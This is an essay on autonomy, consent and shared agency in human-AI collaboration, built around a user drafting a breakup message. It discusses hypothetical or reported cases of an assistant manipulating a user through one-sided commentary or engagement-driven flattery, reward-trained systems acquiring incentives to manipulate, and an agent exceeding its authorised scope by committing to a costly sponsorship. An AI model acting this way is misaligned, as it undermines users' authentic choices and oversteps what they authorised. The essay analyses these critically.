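# Autonomy, consent and agency in collaboration between people and AI systems

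## What do agency, autonomy and consent mean?

Autonomy is self-government. An autonomous person makes and carries out decisions based on their own values. Consent is permission for someone to do something that would otherwise wrong the person giving it. Philosophers and medical ethicists developed both ideas with rulers, doctors and researchers in mind, and both now apply to the ordinary use of artificial intelligence. People ask AI assistants, which are general-purpose conversational systems, for answers, advice and drafts. Some talk to AI companions, which companies offer as friends, partners or confidants, and some let AI agents carry out errands such as booking, buying or sending messages. In all these cases, a person shares part of their thinking or acting with a system that a company has built and can adjust. This raises the questions of whether the person validly consented to the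 arrangement and whether they are still the one deciding while it lasts.

Suppose Nora and Paul separated in the spring after six years together. Nora wants to write to him about the furniture still in his flat and tell him she would rather not stay in touch, and she has started the message four times. One evening she pastes their last exchange into an AI assistant, explains the situation and asks for help. She and the assistant go through a dozen drafts in an hour, and she sends the last one.

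### Agency and authenticity

Official guidelines on AI regularly call for protecting human autonomy, but the term means different things in different guidelines. Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, pointed out that the European Commission's expert group wants AI systems not to coerce, deceive or manipulate people without justification, while other documents call for human control over automated systems. A rule against manipulating voters doesn't help a passenger who cannot override a driverless car. Prunkl explains the difference by arguing that autonomy has two parts, agency and authenticity, and that some guidelines are about one and some about the other.

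Agency is the capacity to form intentions, make decisions, and act on them effectively. For Prunkl, this also requires meaningful options, because a person with nothing worthwhile to choose between has little agency, however strong their will. Authenticity means that a person's values and wants are their own, not the product of influence they would reject.

Either can fail while the other holds. Suppose Nora knows she wants to send two civil sentences about the furniture and a goodbye. Because an assistant has written every awkward message for her for two years, she can no longer judge whether a draft expresses what she means. The wish is her own, but she can't carry it out, and she sends something long and apologetic because she can't see how to fix it. Prunkl lists this loss of competence among the ways AI may damage agency. The others are lost opportunities (a biased algorithm that keeps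 patients from treatment), lost freedoms (mass surveillance) and paternalism.

Now suppose that Nora writes easily and controls what goes out, but the assistant has only her side of the story and responds to each draft with remarks about how badly Paul treated her. By the end of the hour she wants to hurt him. She writes a cruel message with some skill, sends it, and gets the effect she intended, so her agency is intact. But her desire to hurt him came from an hour of one-sided commentary, and it is not authentic if she would disown it on realizing that. Prunkl lists manipulation among the threats to authenticity, along with deception, the shaping of beliefs by selective content, and adaptive preference formation, in which people come to want whatever is available.

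Engineers apply the same words to machines in a weaker sense. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, use "functional autonomy" to mean operating without outside control, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. They think human autonomy also requires the ability to weigh one's ends and resist impulses. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a matter of degree with seven dimensions, including representing the surroundings, planning, learning and working independently. Even a sponge larva looking for a place on the reef has a little agency in this sense. Calling a program an AI agent therefore means that it pursues goals over several steps, and implies nothing about the autonomy of the person using it.

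### Four accounts of autonomy

Everyone's wants have causes, mostly outside the person, so an account of autonomy has to distinguish the influences that undermine self-government from those that don't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), philosophers widely agree on the clearest threats to autonomy, such as brainwashing and addiction, but not on what makes them threats.

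Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin explained autonomy in terms of the structure of a person's desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as Nora's urge to send a cutting reply. A second-order desire is a desire about another desire, such as her wish that this urge did not move her. On Frankfurt's account, Nora governs herself when her highest-order desires favour the desire that moves her to act. Sending the reply is therefore her own act if she endorses the urge, but not if she wishes it did not move her.

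The standard objection is that this theory leads to a regress. If a first-order desire counts as Nora's own only when a second-order desire backs it, it is unclear why the second-order desire doesn't need backing from a third-order one. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) sorts rival versions of the theory by how they respond. Frankfurt appealed first to a person's decisive commitments and later to satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explain as an absence of restlessness or resistance towards one's motives. Satisfaction stops the regress, but an influence thorough enough to reshape what Nora wants could also leave her satisfied with her new desires, and on this account the origin of her higher-order attitudes is irrelevant.

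Other philosophers, including Susan Wolf, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, require that a person's motives respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what they do. Suppose Nora learns, halfway through the drafting, that Paul's father died last week. If the news could make her wait, she meets this requirement. If she is so set on sending the message that no fact about Paul could change her mind, she is not governing herself properly, even though she fully endorses what she is doing. This account fails to distinguish governing oneself badly from not governing oneself at all. A person can make a poor decision that is entirely their own. Somebody also has to decide which reasons count, which gives outsiders a say in whether Nora's choice is really hers.

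John Christman's answer is that Nora's wish to hurt Paul is authentic if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting critically on how it came about, provided the reflection itself was free of distorting influences. The conversation log would help her trace how the wish developed. In her opening request she wrote that she was mostly sad and a little relieved, and by the ninth draft she was calling Paul contemptible. Reading the log back, she might recognise something she had long avoided saying, in which case the anger is hers, or she might feel dismay, which would suggest that she is alienated from it.

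Christman's condition needs a way to tell distorting influences from ordinary ones, and stipulating that indoctrination distorts while upbringing does not fails to explain the difference. *Autonomy, ethical*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives part of the answer. Nobody creates their values from nothing, so autonomy can only require the capacity to assess them critically. This handles most cases, but it helps less when the influence has changed the standards a person uses to assess their values. Christman's account is still the easiest of these to apply, because it suggests a test. Prunkl concludes from this that watching what users do cannot show whether an AI system manipulates them, so researchers have to find out whether users endorse their decisions when they get the chance to reflect.

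All three accounts can be read as describing a person alone with their desires. Feminist philosophers objected that much of the earlier writing on autonomy assumed a self cut off from the social relations in which people live, a picture that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes as "atomistic". Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar brought these criticisms together, and the accounts that grew out of them are known as relational. On many of these accounts, autonomy depends on self-respect and trust in one's own judgement, which other people can strengthen or weaken. If Paul spent six years correcting how Nora put things, she may now accept any wording that sounds more confident than hers. She would then endorse the assistant's draft, and could give reasons for it, without having formed a view of her own.

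Relational accounts explain well why a steady adviser can do harm without saying anything false. But if a person needs decent social conditions to be autonomous, then people who live under bad ones are not autonomous, and it becomes easier to justify deciding things for them. The worse Paul treated Nora, the weaker her claim to decide for herself would be, even though relational accounts were meant to support people in her position.

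### Consent and its conditions

Autonomy is a condition a person is in, while consent is something a person does that changes what others may do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent has a fixed form in which one party consents to another doing a particular thing to them, under a particular description. That description limits what is permitted. When Nora pastes in her exchange with Paul and asks for a draft, she permits the company's system to process her words to write one, but she doesn't permit the system to send it or the company to publish the exchange. Some philosophers take consent to be a state of mind and others an outward act. In medicine, consent requires at least some outward sign, which may be as slight as not protesting when a nurse approaches with a syringe, though the patient's state of mind still affects whether the sign counts.

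The sign has its effect only if the consent is valid, which requires the person to be competent, informed and free to refuse. Competence is the capacity to understand the matter and decide about it, and it works as a threshold. Nora's sadness does not put her below it, and neither would poor judgement, but a small child or someone in delirium is below it.

The information condition is hard to meet because telling people something does not ensure that they understand it. Many participants in clinical trials are told that the aim is scientific knowledge and that they may receive a placebo, yet still overestimate how much the trial will benefit them. Bioethicists call this the therapeutic misconception. Longer forms do not solve the problem, since a form that lists every serious risk can be too long to take in. It is also unclear which facts matter. Courts have used three standards: what professionals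 customarily disclose, what a reasonable person would find relevant, and what this particular person would find relevant given their own aims. Nora may not mind if the company keeps her text to train later models, but someone writing to a former partner during a custody dispute might mind a great deal. Philosophers also disagree about whether consent is valid when the person has not understood. Some hold that a fair opportunity to understand is enough, and others that without actual understanding nobody has authorised anything.

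Consent is voluntary when it does not result from coercion, manipulation or the lack of an acceptable alternative. Coercion is usually defined as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless they agree. The lack of an alternative is more contentious. A poor patient who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial seems to have no real choice. But a rich patient who must take an unpleasant drug or die has no decent alternative either, and it would be absurd to say that her doctor may not give it to her. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer respond that an offer undermines consent only when the offer itself unfairly takes options away, as a robber's does. Others maintain that having no decent alternative weakens voluntariness to some extent even when nobody makes a threat.

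Refusal has lower requirements than permission. A patient who turns down surgery because of a simple misunderstanding has not decided autonomously, but doctors still may not operate by force. If Nora tells the assistant to stop, it must stop even if she is not well informed.

*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) distinguishes two senses of "informed consent". In the first, consent is an autonomous authorisation. The person intentionally authorises someone to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. Giving in or going along is not enough. In the second, consent is an approval that satisfies an institution's rules, whatever they are. A mature fifteen-year-old can authorise a treatment in the first sense even if the law treats the consent as void. An adult who signs a form without reading it may satisfy every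 rule without authorising anything. The same is true of Nora if she pressed "I agree" when she opened her account and remembers none of it.

The gap between the two can be wide even where professionals take consent seriously. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, report a 1982 survey of American physicians on what "informed consent" meant. Only 26 per cent mentioned the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment, and most seem to have thought of it as explaining things to the patient. Beauchamp and Faden argue that institutions should model their rules on autonomous authorisation, but accept that institutions may also consider cost and efficiency.

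In their 1986 book, Faden and Beauchamp define autonomous action by three conditions (intention, understanding and the absence of control). They consider separately whether authenticity is also necessary, a question that matters a good deal for AI. If authenticity is not necessary, a person whose wants someone else has reshaped can still give valid consent, provided they understand what they are agreeing to and nobody controls the decision itself. Requiring authenticity would put many everyday consents in doubt.

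### Manipulation

Manipulation can make a person's consent less voluntary and their wants less authentic. Broadly, it is influence that gets around a person's judgement instead of giving them reasons. Philosophers disagree about what getting around someone's judgement involves.

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert when the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. This distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers reasons to weigh, and from coercion, which leaves only one sensible option, because both are done openly. On this account, deception is a kind of manipulation that works by planting false beliefs. A nudge, which changes the setting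 in which people choose to steer them towards one option, may or may not be manipulative. A nutrition label is not, but placing healthy food at eye level plausibly is, because it relies on a bias that diners do not notice.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is often open. In an example he takes from Anne Barnhill, a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear. The daughter sees what he is doing, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. Susser and colleagues reply to cases like this that the manipulator probably tried to hide the strategy and failed. That reply does not fit another of Klenk's cases, in which a man openly tries to win a promotion by repeatedly offering drinks to a rival who is a recovering alcoholic. Klenk adds that if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation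 once the victim sees through it, so victims could seem at fault for not having looked harder.

On Klenk's own definition, one party manipulates another when they aim to get the other to do, think or feel something and disregard whether their method reveals any reasons the other may have for doing so. He first called this careless influence, but renamed it the indifference view in *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024) because a manipulator may choose the method with great care. He also dropped the requirement that the influence be intended, so it only needs to have a function. A video site's recommendation system can therefore be manipulative if its purpose is to keep people watching and its choice of the next video doesn't depend on whether the viewer has reason to watch it.

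Suppose the assistant makes warm remarks about Nora's courage because such remarks keep people in the conversation. If a notice above the text box explained this plainly, the influence would no longer be hidden, and Susser and colleagues would expect her to allow for it as she does for a salesman's flattery. On the indifference view, the remarks would still be manipulative. That view suits AI systems better, since nobody has to prove what a designer or a model intended. But it is so broad that parents who coax small children count as manipulators, which is why Klenk does not treat manipulation as wrong in itself. He also concedes that the account risks labelling too many generative AI systems manipulative. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so any loss of autonomy has to be shown by testing.

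### How companies train assistants and measure their use

Much of an assistant's manner comes from training on human feedback. Developers start with a language model that has learned to continue text. They have it produce two or more answers to the same request and ask people which they prefer. They then usually train a second model to predict those preferences by giving each answer a score, r. In a common formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores mean even odds and a one-point lead means about 73 per cent. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. Developers also use other signals, such as automatic checks on code and ratings by other models, but training on people's ratings favours what raters like when they rate. A rater who compares two replies to Nora does not know how Paul will take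 the message or how she will feel about it in a month.

Once a product is in use, companies also measure engagement, including how long sessions last, how many messages people send, and how many users return the next day or month. In engagement optimisation, a team tries two versions of a product on different groups of users and keeps the one with the higher figures, or uses the figures in training. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) warn that a system which learns from approval, clicks or watch time can score well by manipulating people, even if its designers did not intend it. They say such a system has an incentive to manipulate when doing so raises its reward in training, but stress that it may never act on that incentive. Engagement figures cannot be used to tell whether it has, because Nora's hour and dozen drafts would look the same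 whether the assistant helped her find her words or kept her angry enough to go on typing.

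## Why would collaboration with AI depend on autonomy and consent?

In the ordinary sense, Nora and the assistant wrote the message together. If so, her autonomy and consent may matter for more than her own welfare, because they may determine whether the hour counted as joint work at all. That depends on what acting together involves, and researchers who study people and AI systems have repeatedly borrowed an account of it from the philosopher Michael Bratman.

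### Bratman's account of acting together

Two strangers on a crowded pavement adjust to each other to avoid colliding, but they are not taking a walk together. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, explains the difference by what each person intends. In a 1992 article, he identified three features of what he called shared cooperative activity. Cila (2022), in *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, illustrates them with two flatmates, John and Bob, cleaning their living room. Both are committed to the joint activity, so they keep going until the room is clean, even though John wants a tidy flat and Bob hopes to find a lost earphone. They are mutually responsive, so John finishes dusting before Bob starts vacuuming. They are also committed to mutual support, so Bob will lift the sofa if John needs to clean under it.

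A common goal is not enough for collaboration if people intend to reach it in incompatible ways. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, two people both intend to paint a house, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. Bratman calls the steps each person plans to take towards the goal "sub-plans". The painters' sub-plans do not mesh, because they cannot both be carried out. The painters can share an intention before they agree on a colour, but each must intend that their plans will end up compatible.

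Bratman's later version of the theory has five building blocks. When two people share an intention to travel to Boston together:

- each intends that the two of them travel there;
- each intends that this happen partly by way of the other's intention that they do so;
- each intends that it happen through sub-plans that mesh and through responsiveness to each other;
- each will keep the intention, other things equal, if and only if the other does;
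- all of this is largely out in the open between them.

Bratman claims that these conditions are sufficient for a shared intention when they work as they should, but he doesn't claim that they are necessary. He also limits the theory to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others, so it fits duets and quartets better than orchestras with conductors.

To show why the intentions have to interlock, Bratman (2014) imagines someone who intends that "we" go to San Francisco and plans to do it by throwing the other person into the boot of his car. Bratman calls this going together in the "mafia sense". The driver intends that both of them go, and the victim may have wanted to go too, but the driver's plan works whatever the victim intends.

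### Threats and deception

Blomberg (2021), in *Intentional cooperation and acting as part of a single body*, uses the term "brute coercion" for bypassing another person's intentions altogether. For example, a cook who handcuffs a friend to a broken oven door to keep it shut is not making dinner with her, even if she had wanted to make dinner. People more often draw others into a plan with threats or lies than with force, and a threat works by giving the victim a new intention. If the cook threatens his friend until she agrees to chop the onions, she does intend that they make dinner, and she may coordinate well with him.

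Bratman wrote in his 2014 book on shared agency that a coerced activity "seems ill-described as a cooperative activity" but may still be a shared intentional one (quoted in the lecture notes *Joint Action*). His example was a group of British prisoners of war who share an intention with their Japanese captors to build a bridge over the River Kwai. In the 2022 lecture, he asked whether people who share an intention always have obligations to each other, and listed as hard cases those where one participant has coerced or seriously deceived the other. These are hard cases only if people can share an intention despite the coercion or deception.

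A lie about how the work is being done can prevent a shared intention, even though a lie that gets someone to join can leave the shared plan intact. Suppose John will clean only with ecological products, and Bob secretly adds a chemical cleaner to the bucket. Cila points out that their sub-plans then fail to mesh.

Whether the prisoners and their captors cooperate is partly a matter of definition. Bratman said his distinction involved "a bit of linguistic legislation". *Joint Action* objects that this leaves no way to decide between him and John Searle, who held that shared intention implies cooperation. Salomone-Sehr's definition, in *Cooperation*, does not rely on shared intention. On this definition, people cooperate when their activities interlock to serve a common purpose and none of them undermines another's agency in the process. Coercion undermines agency by bypassing it, and exploitation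 by hijacking it. In Salomone-Sehr's example, one footballer threatens another into letting her take the glory, and the two then share an intention to score together. They coordinate well and score, but it sounds wrong to call this cooperation.

### From joint action to autonomy and consent

The claim that collaboration requires autonomy and consent can be read in at least three ways. The constitutive reading is that collaboration cannot exist without them. The moral reading is that collaboration without them is possible but wrongs the person. The practical reading is that collaboration without them may wrong nobody but works badly. Each step of the argument from Bratman's account supports a different reading.

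It starts from the premise that people collaborate only if they contribute through their own agency. The car boot example supports this premise, and the premise supports the constitutive reading. If the assistant had access to Nora's email and sent the fourth draft while she was still deciding, they would have drafted the message together but not sent it together. The premise requires only that a person exercise agency, though, not that they endorse the whole plan or even care about it. Salomone-Sehr describes a man called Claude on a climbing wall, whose friend Dominique starts calling out which holds to grab. He would rather be left alone, but he follows her instructions so as not to upset her. He has no intention of being taught, yet the two are cooperating, since he still decides where to put his hands.

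The next premise is that an intention produced by coercion, manipulation or serious deception does not authorise what other people do in reliance on it. This follows from the conditions of valid consent, and it supports the moral reading. The prisoners do build the bridge with their captors, and the captors wrong them by forcing them to do it. Similarly, someone who uses an AI assistant because the company lied about who reads the conversations has still been working with the assistant, and her complaint is that the company deceived her. Under Salomone-Sehr's definition, the point would be constitutive because these cases would not count as "cooperation", but the wrong would be the same.

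Under this premise, some joint work may not require consent. Two neighbours who clear snow from a shared path, for example, may do nothing that needs the other's permission. People who use an AI assistant usually do have something to permit, because a company processes and often stores what they write.

Once the work is under way, mutual responsiveness requires each person to notice when the plans stop fitting, which means judging the other's contributions against their own aims. If Nora can no longer tell whether a draft expresses what she means, she cannot do this. The assistant will still respond to her corrections, but it will learn little from them about what she wants. This supports the practical reading.

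Authenticity is mostly a practical condition too. Bratman allows people to act together for different reasons, as when one person helps paint a house because she can't stand the colour and another because of the mildew. He does not ask where the reasons came from. If an hour of one-sided commentary has made Nora want to hurt Paul, she can still participate fully in writing a cruel message. The collaboration succeeds at something she would reject on reflection, and if the commentary was manipulative, it may also have wronged her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an overly manipulative motive might compromise whether the activity counts as shared. That would support the constitutive reading, but the entry gives no test for when a motive is manipulative enough to do this.

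The argument therefore supports only a qualified version of the claim that collaboration requires autonomy and consent. Collaboration cannot exist without some exercise of agency. When it involves acts that need permission, it is permissible only with valid consent. Authenticity matters mainly because without it the work may not serve the person doing it.

### Whether an AI system can be a collaborator

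All of this assumes that a person can collaborate with the assistant. In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) argue that people cannot collaborate with current AI systems. In their view, collaborators have similar status, or at least behave as if they did, and are capable of comparable intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility. A machine may have considerable independence in how it pursues its ends, but a human always chooses those ends, a relationship they call heteronomy, or government by another. They add that AI in the workplace mainly extends capital rather than labour, since the employer will usually own the AI "co-worker", and they doubt that calling this collaboration is compatible with being open about it.

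Zhang and Varshney's *Conceptualizing Agency* reaches a similar conclusion from the way people explain what they are doing. An actor who doesn't grasp the whole of a play can defer to the playwright, who knows what the two of them are trying to achieve. If the playwright replaces the actor with a program that generates a voice, he no longer has a partner who understands the purpose. When someone asks him why a line came out as it did, he may have to answer that the system just produced it that way. Zhang and Varshney think shared intention requires two conscious subjects who recognise each other as such. They hold that AI systems lack consciousness and that even a perfect model of human minds would not supply this recognition, so improving a system's behaviour could not answer their objection.

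Behaviour still matters to how well people and AI systems work together. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) measured morality, politeness and alignment turn by turn in nearly 27,000 conversations, and found that an AI system can reproduce the signals of cooperation while the human does the cooperative work. A considerate manner therefore doesn't show that an assistant is doing its share. The finding is weaker evidence about what AI systems could do in principle, because it comes from conversations with existing ones.

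One reply to the status objection is to define collaboration by function. *Interacting with Machines* (Schmidt and Loidolt, 2023) classifies interactions by whether the machine shares a goal with the person and whether people have fully anticipated what it may do. If the goals are separate, the interaction is coordination. If a human has set a common goal, it is collaboration when people have programmed all of the machine's possible behaviour, and cooperation when they have not. By these definitions, Nora and the assistant cooperated, since nobody had scripted the drafts.

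Schmidt and Loidolt reserve "social partnership" for subjects who are broadly on a par, and count collaboration and cooperation with machines as partnership only in a weak sense. This concedes much of what Evans and colleagues argue for. It also sets a low bar for agency. An electric toy car programmed to steer in certain ways counts as an agent to a limited degree, though a wind-up toy does not. Someone who collaborates with a machine in this functional sense does not thereby owe it anything, and cannot expect loyalty from it.

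Another reply is that the preconditions apply only to the human. The premises concerned Nora's contribution, her permission and her aims, and none required the assistant to be autonomous or to consent to anything. If Evans and colleagues are right, Nora was using a product, and there was no collaboration for her autonomy to make possible. But a company can deceive a customer through a product as well as through an employee, and a tool that writes drafts will badly serve someone who can't judge them. The moral and practical readings therefore hold almost unchanged even if the objection is correct.

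### The developer as a third party

Someone always chooses a machine's goals. If their interests can differ from the user's, the developer is a third party to the work. The company that built Nora's assistant decided what to reward in training, so it had some influence over every draft.

Joint work can still go well when a third party has aims of its own. The company may want subscriptions while Nora wants a message, just as a piano teacher may want a fee while the pupil wants to play. Problems arise when the aims require different things of the work. If the company wants Nora to keep chatting and she wants to be finished, their sub-plans do not mesh, even if each reply looks helpful. If she doesn't know about the company's aim, the plan is not out in the open either, because she thinks that she and the assistant are working only towards her goal.

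Salomone-Sehr notes that powerful people can use shared intentions. Managers may encourage employees to care about the firm's profits even when higher profits bring the employees nothing or require much more effort from them. A company could do something similar by making an assistant act like a partner in the user's project. The user would then give the effort and trust appropriate between partners, and the company would benefit.

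Counting the developer as a party also changes what Nora has to consent to. Asking for help in writing to Paul does not permit the company to adjust the replies to keep her there longer. Someone who considered only Nora and the assistant would miss this, because they would look for deception in what the assistant wrote about Paul or the furniture.

The objection about status also loses some of its force, because a company consists of people who form intentions and can take responsibility, and Nora might be cooperating with them. Bratman's theory of duets and quartets fits this case poorly, since she has far less knowledge and power than they do. Salomone-Sehr's account fits better because it covers large firms. On that account, workers on an assembly line can cooperate with a director whose plans they neither share nor know, provided nobody undermines their agency. By the same reasoning,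 Nora and the company cooperate through the assistant only if the company does not bypass or hijack her agency. This restores a constitutive reading without any claim about whether machines have minds.

Salomone-Sehr's condition rules out participants who undermine one another or try to. If a system manipulates its users although nobody at the company intended this, it is unclear whether the company has undermined them. If it has not, users may have lost some control even though no partner was uncooperative. Holding the company responsible for the predictable results of how it trains the system would settle the case, but this requires a theory of responsibility that an account of cooperation does not provide.

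### From philosophy to design

Cila used Bratman's three features to sort research on how people work with robots, smart products and software, and drew eleven questions for designers from it. Two are about commitment to the joint activity: whether users can see the agent's intentions and protocols, and which tasks the agent should perform. Seven are about mutual responsiveness, including which of the agent's decisions need the user's approval, when control should pass between user and agent, and how to explain the agent's behaviour. The last two are about mutual support, and cover when the agent should offer help and how it should ask for help.

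Consent requires that users know these things before they commit themselves. Cila takes an example from research on shared household voice assistants. If a woman asks the device where her daughter-in-law is, it might tell her, stall or refuse, and household members should know which before they agree to use it.

In another of Cila's examples, a veteran with post-traumatic stress disorder wears a jacket that tracks his heart rate and muscle tension. When his stress rises, the jacket guides him through deep breathing, and when the stress becomes too great, it holds him still. Physical restraint is close to what Bratman meant to exclude with his car boot example, but the veteran understands in advance how the jacket works and can override it. The override protects him only if he can still use it when he is severely stressed.

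Cila sorts earlier research into questions designers have to answer and suggests starting points, but this does not test whether products built on those suggestions leave people more in control. The question about visible intentions concerns the agent's intentions, but once the developer counts as a party to the collaboration, users would need to see the company's aims as well.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) applies Bratman's conditions to AI agents after something has gone wrong. Yao argues that agents create a "functional illusion" of shared activity because they adjust to feedback, divide a goal into steps and keep track of context. Users respond by trusting them more and checking them less. Yao uses the conditions to find the point at which an agent departed from the plan its user had authorised, as when one that was meant to arrange meetings at Davos agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000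 Swiss francs. Courts could look for that point in the interaction log. A log is good evidence of what a user approved, but much weaker evidence of whether the user understood it or was free to refuse.

The roles can also be reversed, with the system supplying the substance and people carrying it out. Yao discusses the American lawyers who filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Nobody forced them to, and they could have checked every citation. The collaboration failed because they did not check, which is the kind of failure the practical reading describes.

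Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, draws on relational accounts of autonomy to add a requirement of answerability, which means that someone must be able to justify a decision to the people it affects. On this view, a self-driving car that sacrifices its passenger to save several pedestrians may wrong the passenger, who never agreed to it, even though fewer people die. Parks suggests asking passengers beforehand whether the car should protect its occupants or minimise overall harm. That would respect the passenger's consent but could endanger people who were never asked, and Parks acknowledges that pedestrians and cyclists often bear the risks of such cars.

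Answerability is easier to extend to everyone affected. It requires an identifiable person who can explain what happened, apologise and repair the harm. If the assistant misled Nora, that person would have to be someone at the company, since the assistant can write an apology but cannot compensate her or change how the company trains it.

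## What does valid consent to working with an AI system require?

Nora pressed one button when she opened her account with the assistant, but she might have been consenting to any of four things: using the system at all, letting the company collect and remember what she writes, letting the system influence what she believes and wants, and, if she connects her email or bank card, letting it act in her name. Consent to one doesn't imply consent to the others. The usual conditions for valid consent (competence, information and freedom to refuse) are also much easier to meet for some of these than for others.

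### Four things to consent to

Using the assistant is the easiest thing to consent to. Nora is competent, she knows roughly what it does, and she can stop by closing the window. She also needs little foresight, because she reads each draft before deciding what to do with it.

Personal data makes the information condition harder to meet. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, describe a voice actor who agrees to make recordings for audiobook narration. A model trained on the recordings could later produce hate speech or political endorsements in the actor's voice, which nobody could have weighed when the actor agreed. Pistilli and Trevelin call this the scope problem. It extends to facts that a company infers, as when the American retailer Target used purchases such as vitamins and unscented products to work out which customers were pregnant. They also describe a temporality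 problem, which is that removing the influence of someone's data from a trained model is technically hard, so the person cannot withdraw consent in the same way they gave it.

Storage and training therefore need separate permissions, since a company that only stores Nora's conversation can still delete it. An assistant's memory complicates these permissions. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a three-day workshop of thirty experts, notes that as an agent's memory grows, the data in it drifts from the purpose for which the company collected it. If Nora asks in the autumn for advice about a difficult colleague, the assistant may draw on what she wrote about Paul in the spring. She let the company process those words to draft a message, but she probably did not also agree to a lasting record of how she handles conflict.

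An AI system needs a person's consent to influence them only when the influence bypasses their judgement. If the assistant gives Nora a good reason to wait a week before writing to Paul, she has no complaint, even if she didn't ask for advice. Consent is hardest to give when the influence does bypass her judgement. A notice that the replies may affect her views would tell her almost nothing, because the same is true of any book or friend. A notice that explained the purpose of the assistant's praise would tell her more, but it might also weaken the praise's effect.

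People sometimes agree in advance to this sort of influence. A man who wants to stop smoking may ask a friend to nag and shame him. His consent is valid because he chose the purpose and can tell the friend to stop. Terms of service don't state a purpose that Nora chose, and by the time she has reason to stop the influence, it may have changed what she wants.

Actions that an AI system takes in Nora's name bind her and affect other people. A bad draft wastes a minute of her time, but she may be unable to undo a sent message or recover a deposit. When she accepts the terms, the tasks don't exist yet, so she has nothing specific to authorise. She can agree that the system will be able to send messages when she asks, much as someone can hire a secretary without approving any particular letter.

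Accepting the terms once can cover a person's consent to using the system fairly well. It can partly cover consent to data collection, because the terms can at least list what the company stores and why. It covers very little of the system's influence on the user or its actions, because these depend on later conversations and tasks.

### The foresight problem

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a long study mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind, that accepting terms at first use may not cover every case. Many people don't read the terms, and better-written ones would not fix the problem, because even a careful reader cannot anticipate all the uses and effects of a general-purpose system before using it. For example, someone who wants help with an essay may not expect the help to change their opinions, but the researchers cite work in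 which writing assistants primed to favour one side of a contested topic influenced their users' views.

Developers have a similar problem. People use one system as a tutor, an adviser and a friend, and different standards apply to each role. Gabriel and colleagues note that existing tests suit open-ended systems poorly, which makes it hard to ensure that an assistant is safe in every relationship a user might form with it. Pistilli adds in a companion article, Hugging Face's *Can AI Be Consentful?* (2025), that even the creators of AI systems don't fully know what the systems will do with people's data. A surgeon can't promise how an operation will turn out but can name the operation and its known complications, whereas neither the developer nor the user of a general-purpose assistant can write an equivalent list of its uses and risks.

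The system also changes after the user has agreed to it. According to Gabriel and colleagues, updates could let an assistant collect more data and become more persuasive, or start payments and make phone calls imitating the user's voice. Without suitable checks, these changes could bypass the user's consent. Nora might open her account when the assistant can only write text, and find two years later that it can spend money.

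People can still validly consent to open-ended arrangements, as they do when they hire a gardener or start psychotherapy. They agree on a purpose, rule some things out, and expect the other party to ask when something new comes up. A user can do the same with an AI system, although this works better for the system's actions than for its influence on the user. Nora can tell an agent to spend no more than 300 euros, but she can't usefully set a numerical limit on how much an assistant lowers her opinion of Paul. Gabriel and colleagues call for research into ways of renewing consent over time without exhausting the user. They suggest borrowing from shared decision-making between doctors and patients.

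### Singh's criteria

If consent has to be renewed, the system needs some way of telling whether it has been given. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, asks what a software agent should check before it relies on somebody's consent. He takes up the dispute over whether consent is a state of mind or an outward act, and resolves it by borrowing three standpoints from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication:

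- From the objective standpoint, consent is a social act that gives another party a power. Others must be able to observe it, and the person must perform it without coercion.
- From the subjective standpoint, consent is an intentional mental act. The person must be mentally fit, mean to consent and pay attention, and their beliefs must be true and include the relevant facts.
- From the practical standpoint, consent has to be justified in its social setting. The rules of the setting, such as a minimum age, must allow it, and the party receiving consent must not subjugate or mislead the person giving it.

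Nora's click on "I agree" does well objectively, since it is on record and nobody forced her. It does badly subjectively, because she wasn't paying attention and had few beliefs about the terms, true or false. The practical result is mixed, since the company may not have misled her but she couldn't negotiate. Singh traces the click to a doctrine called "notice and choice", under which a company respects people's privacy if it discloses what it does with their information and asks them to agree. The doctrine spread because a company can implement it by recording a click, which is much easier than finding out whether anyone was paying attention.

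Attention is the most useful addition to the standard conditions of competence, information and voluntariness. A competent adult who has all the facts may still approve something out of habit, and the standard conditions do not always rule this out.

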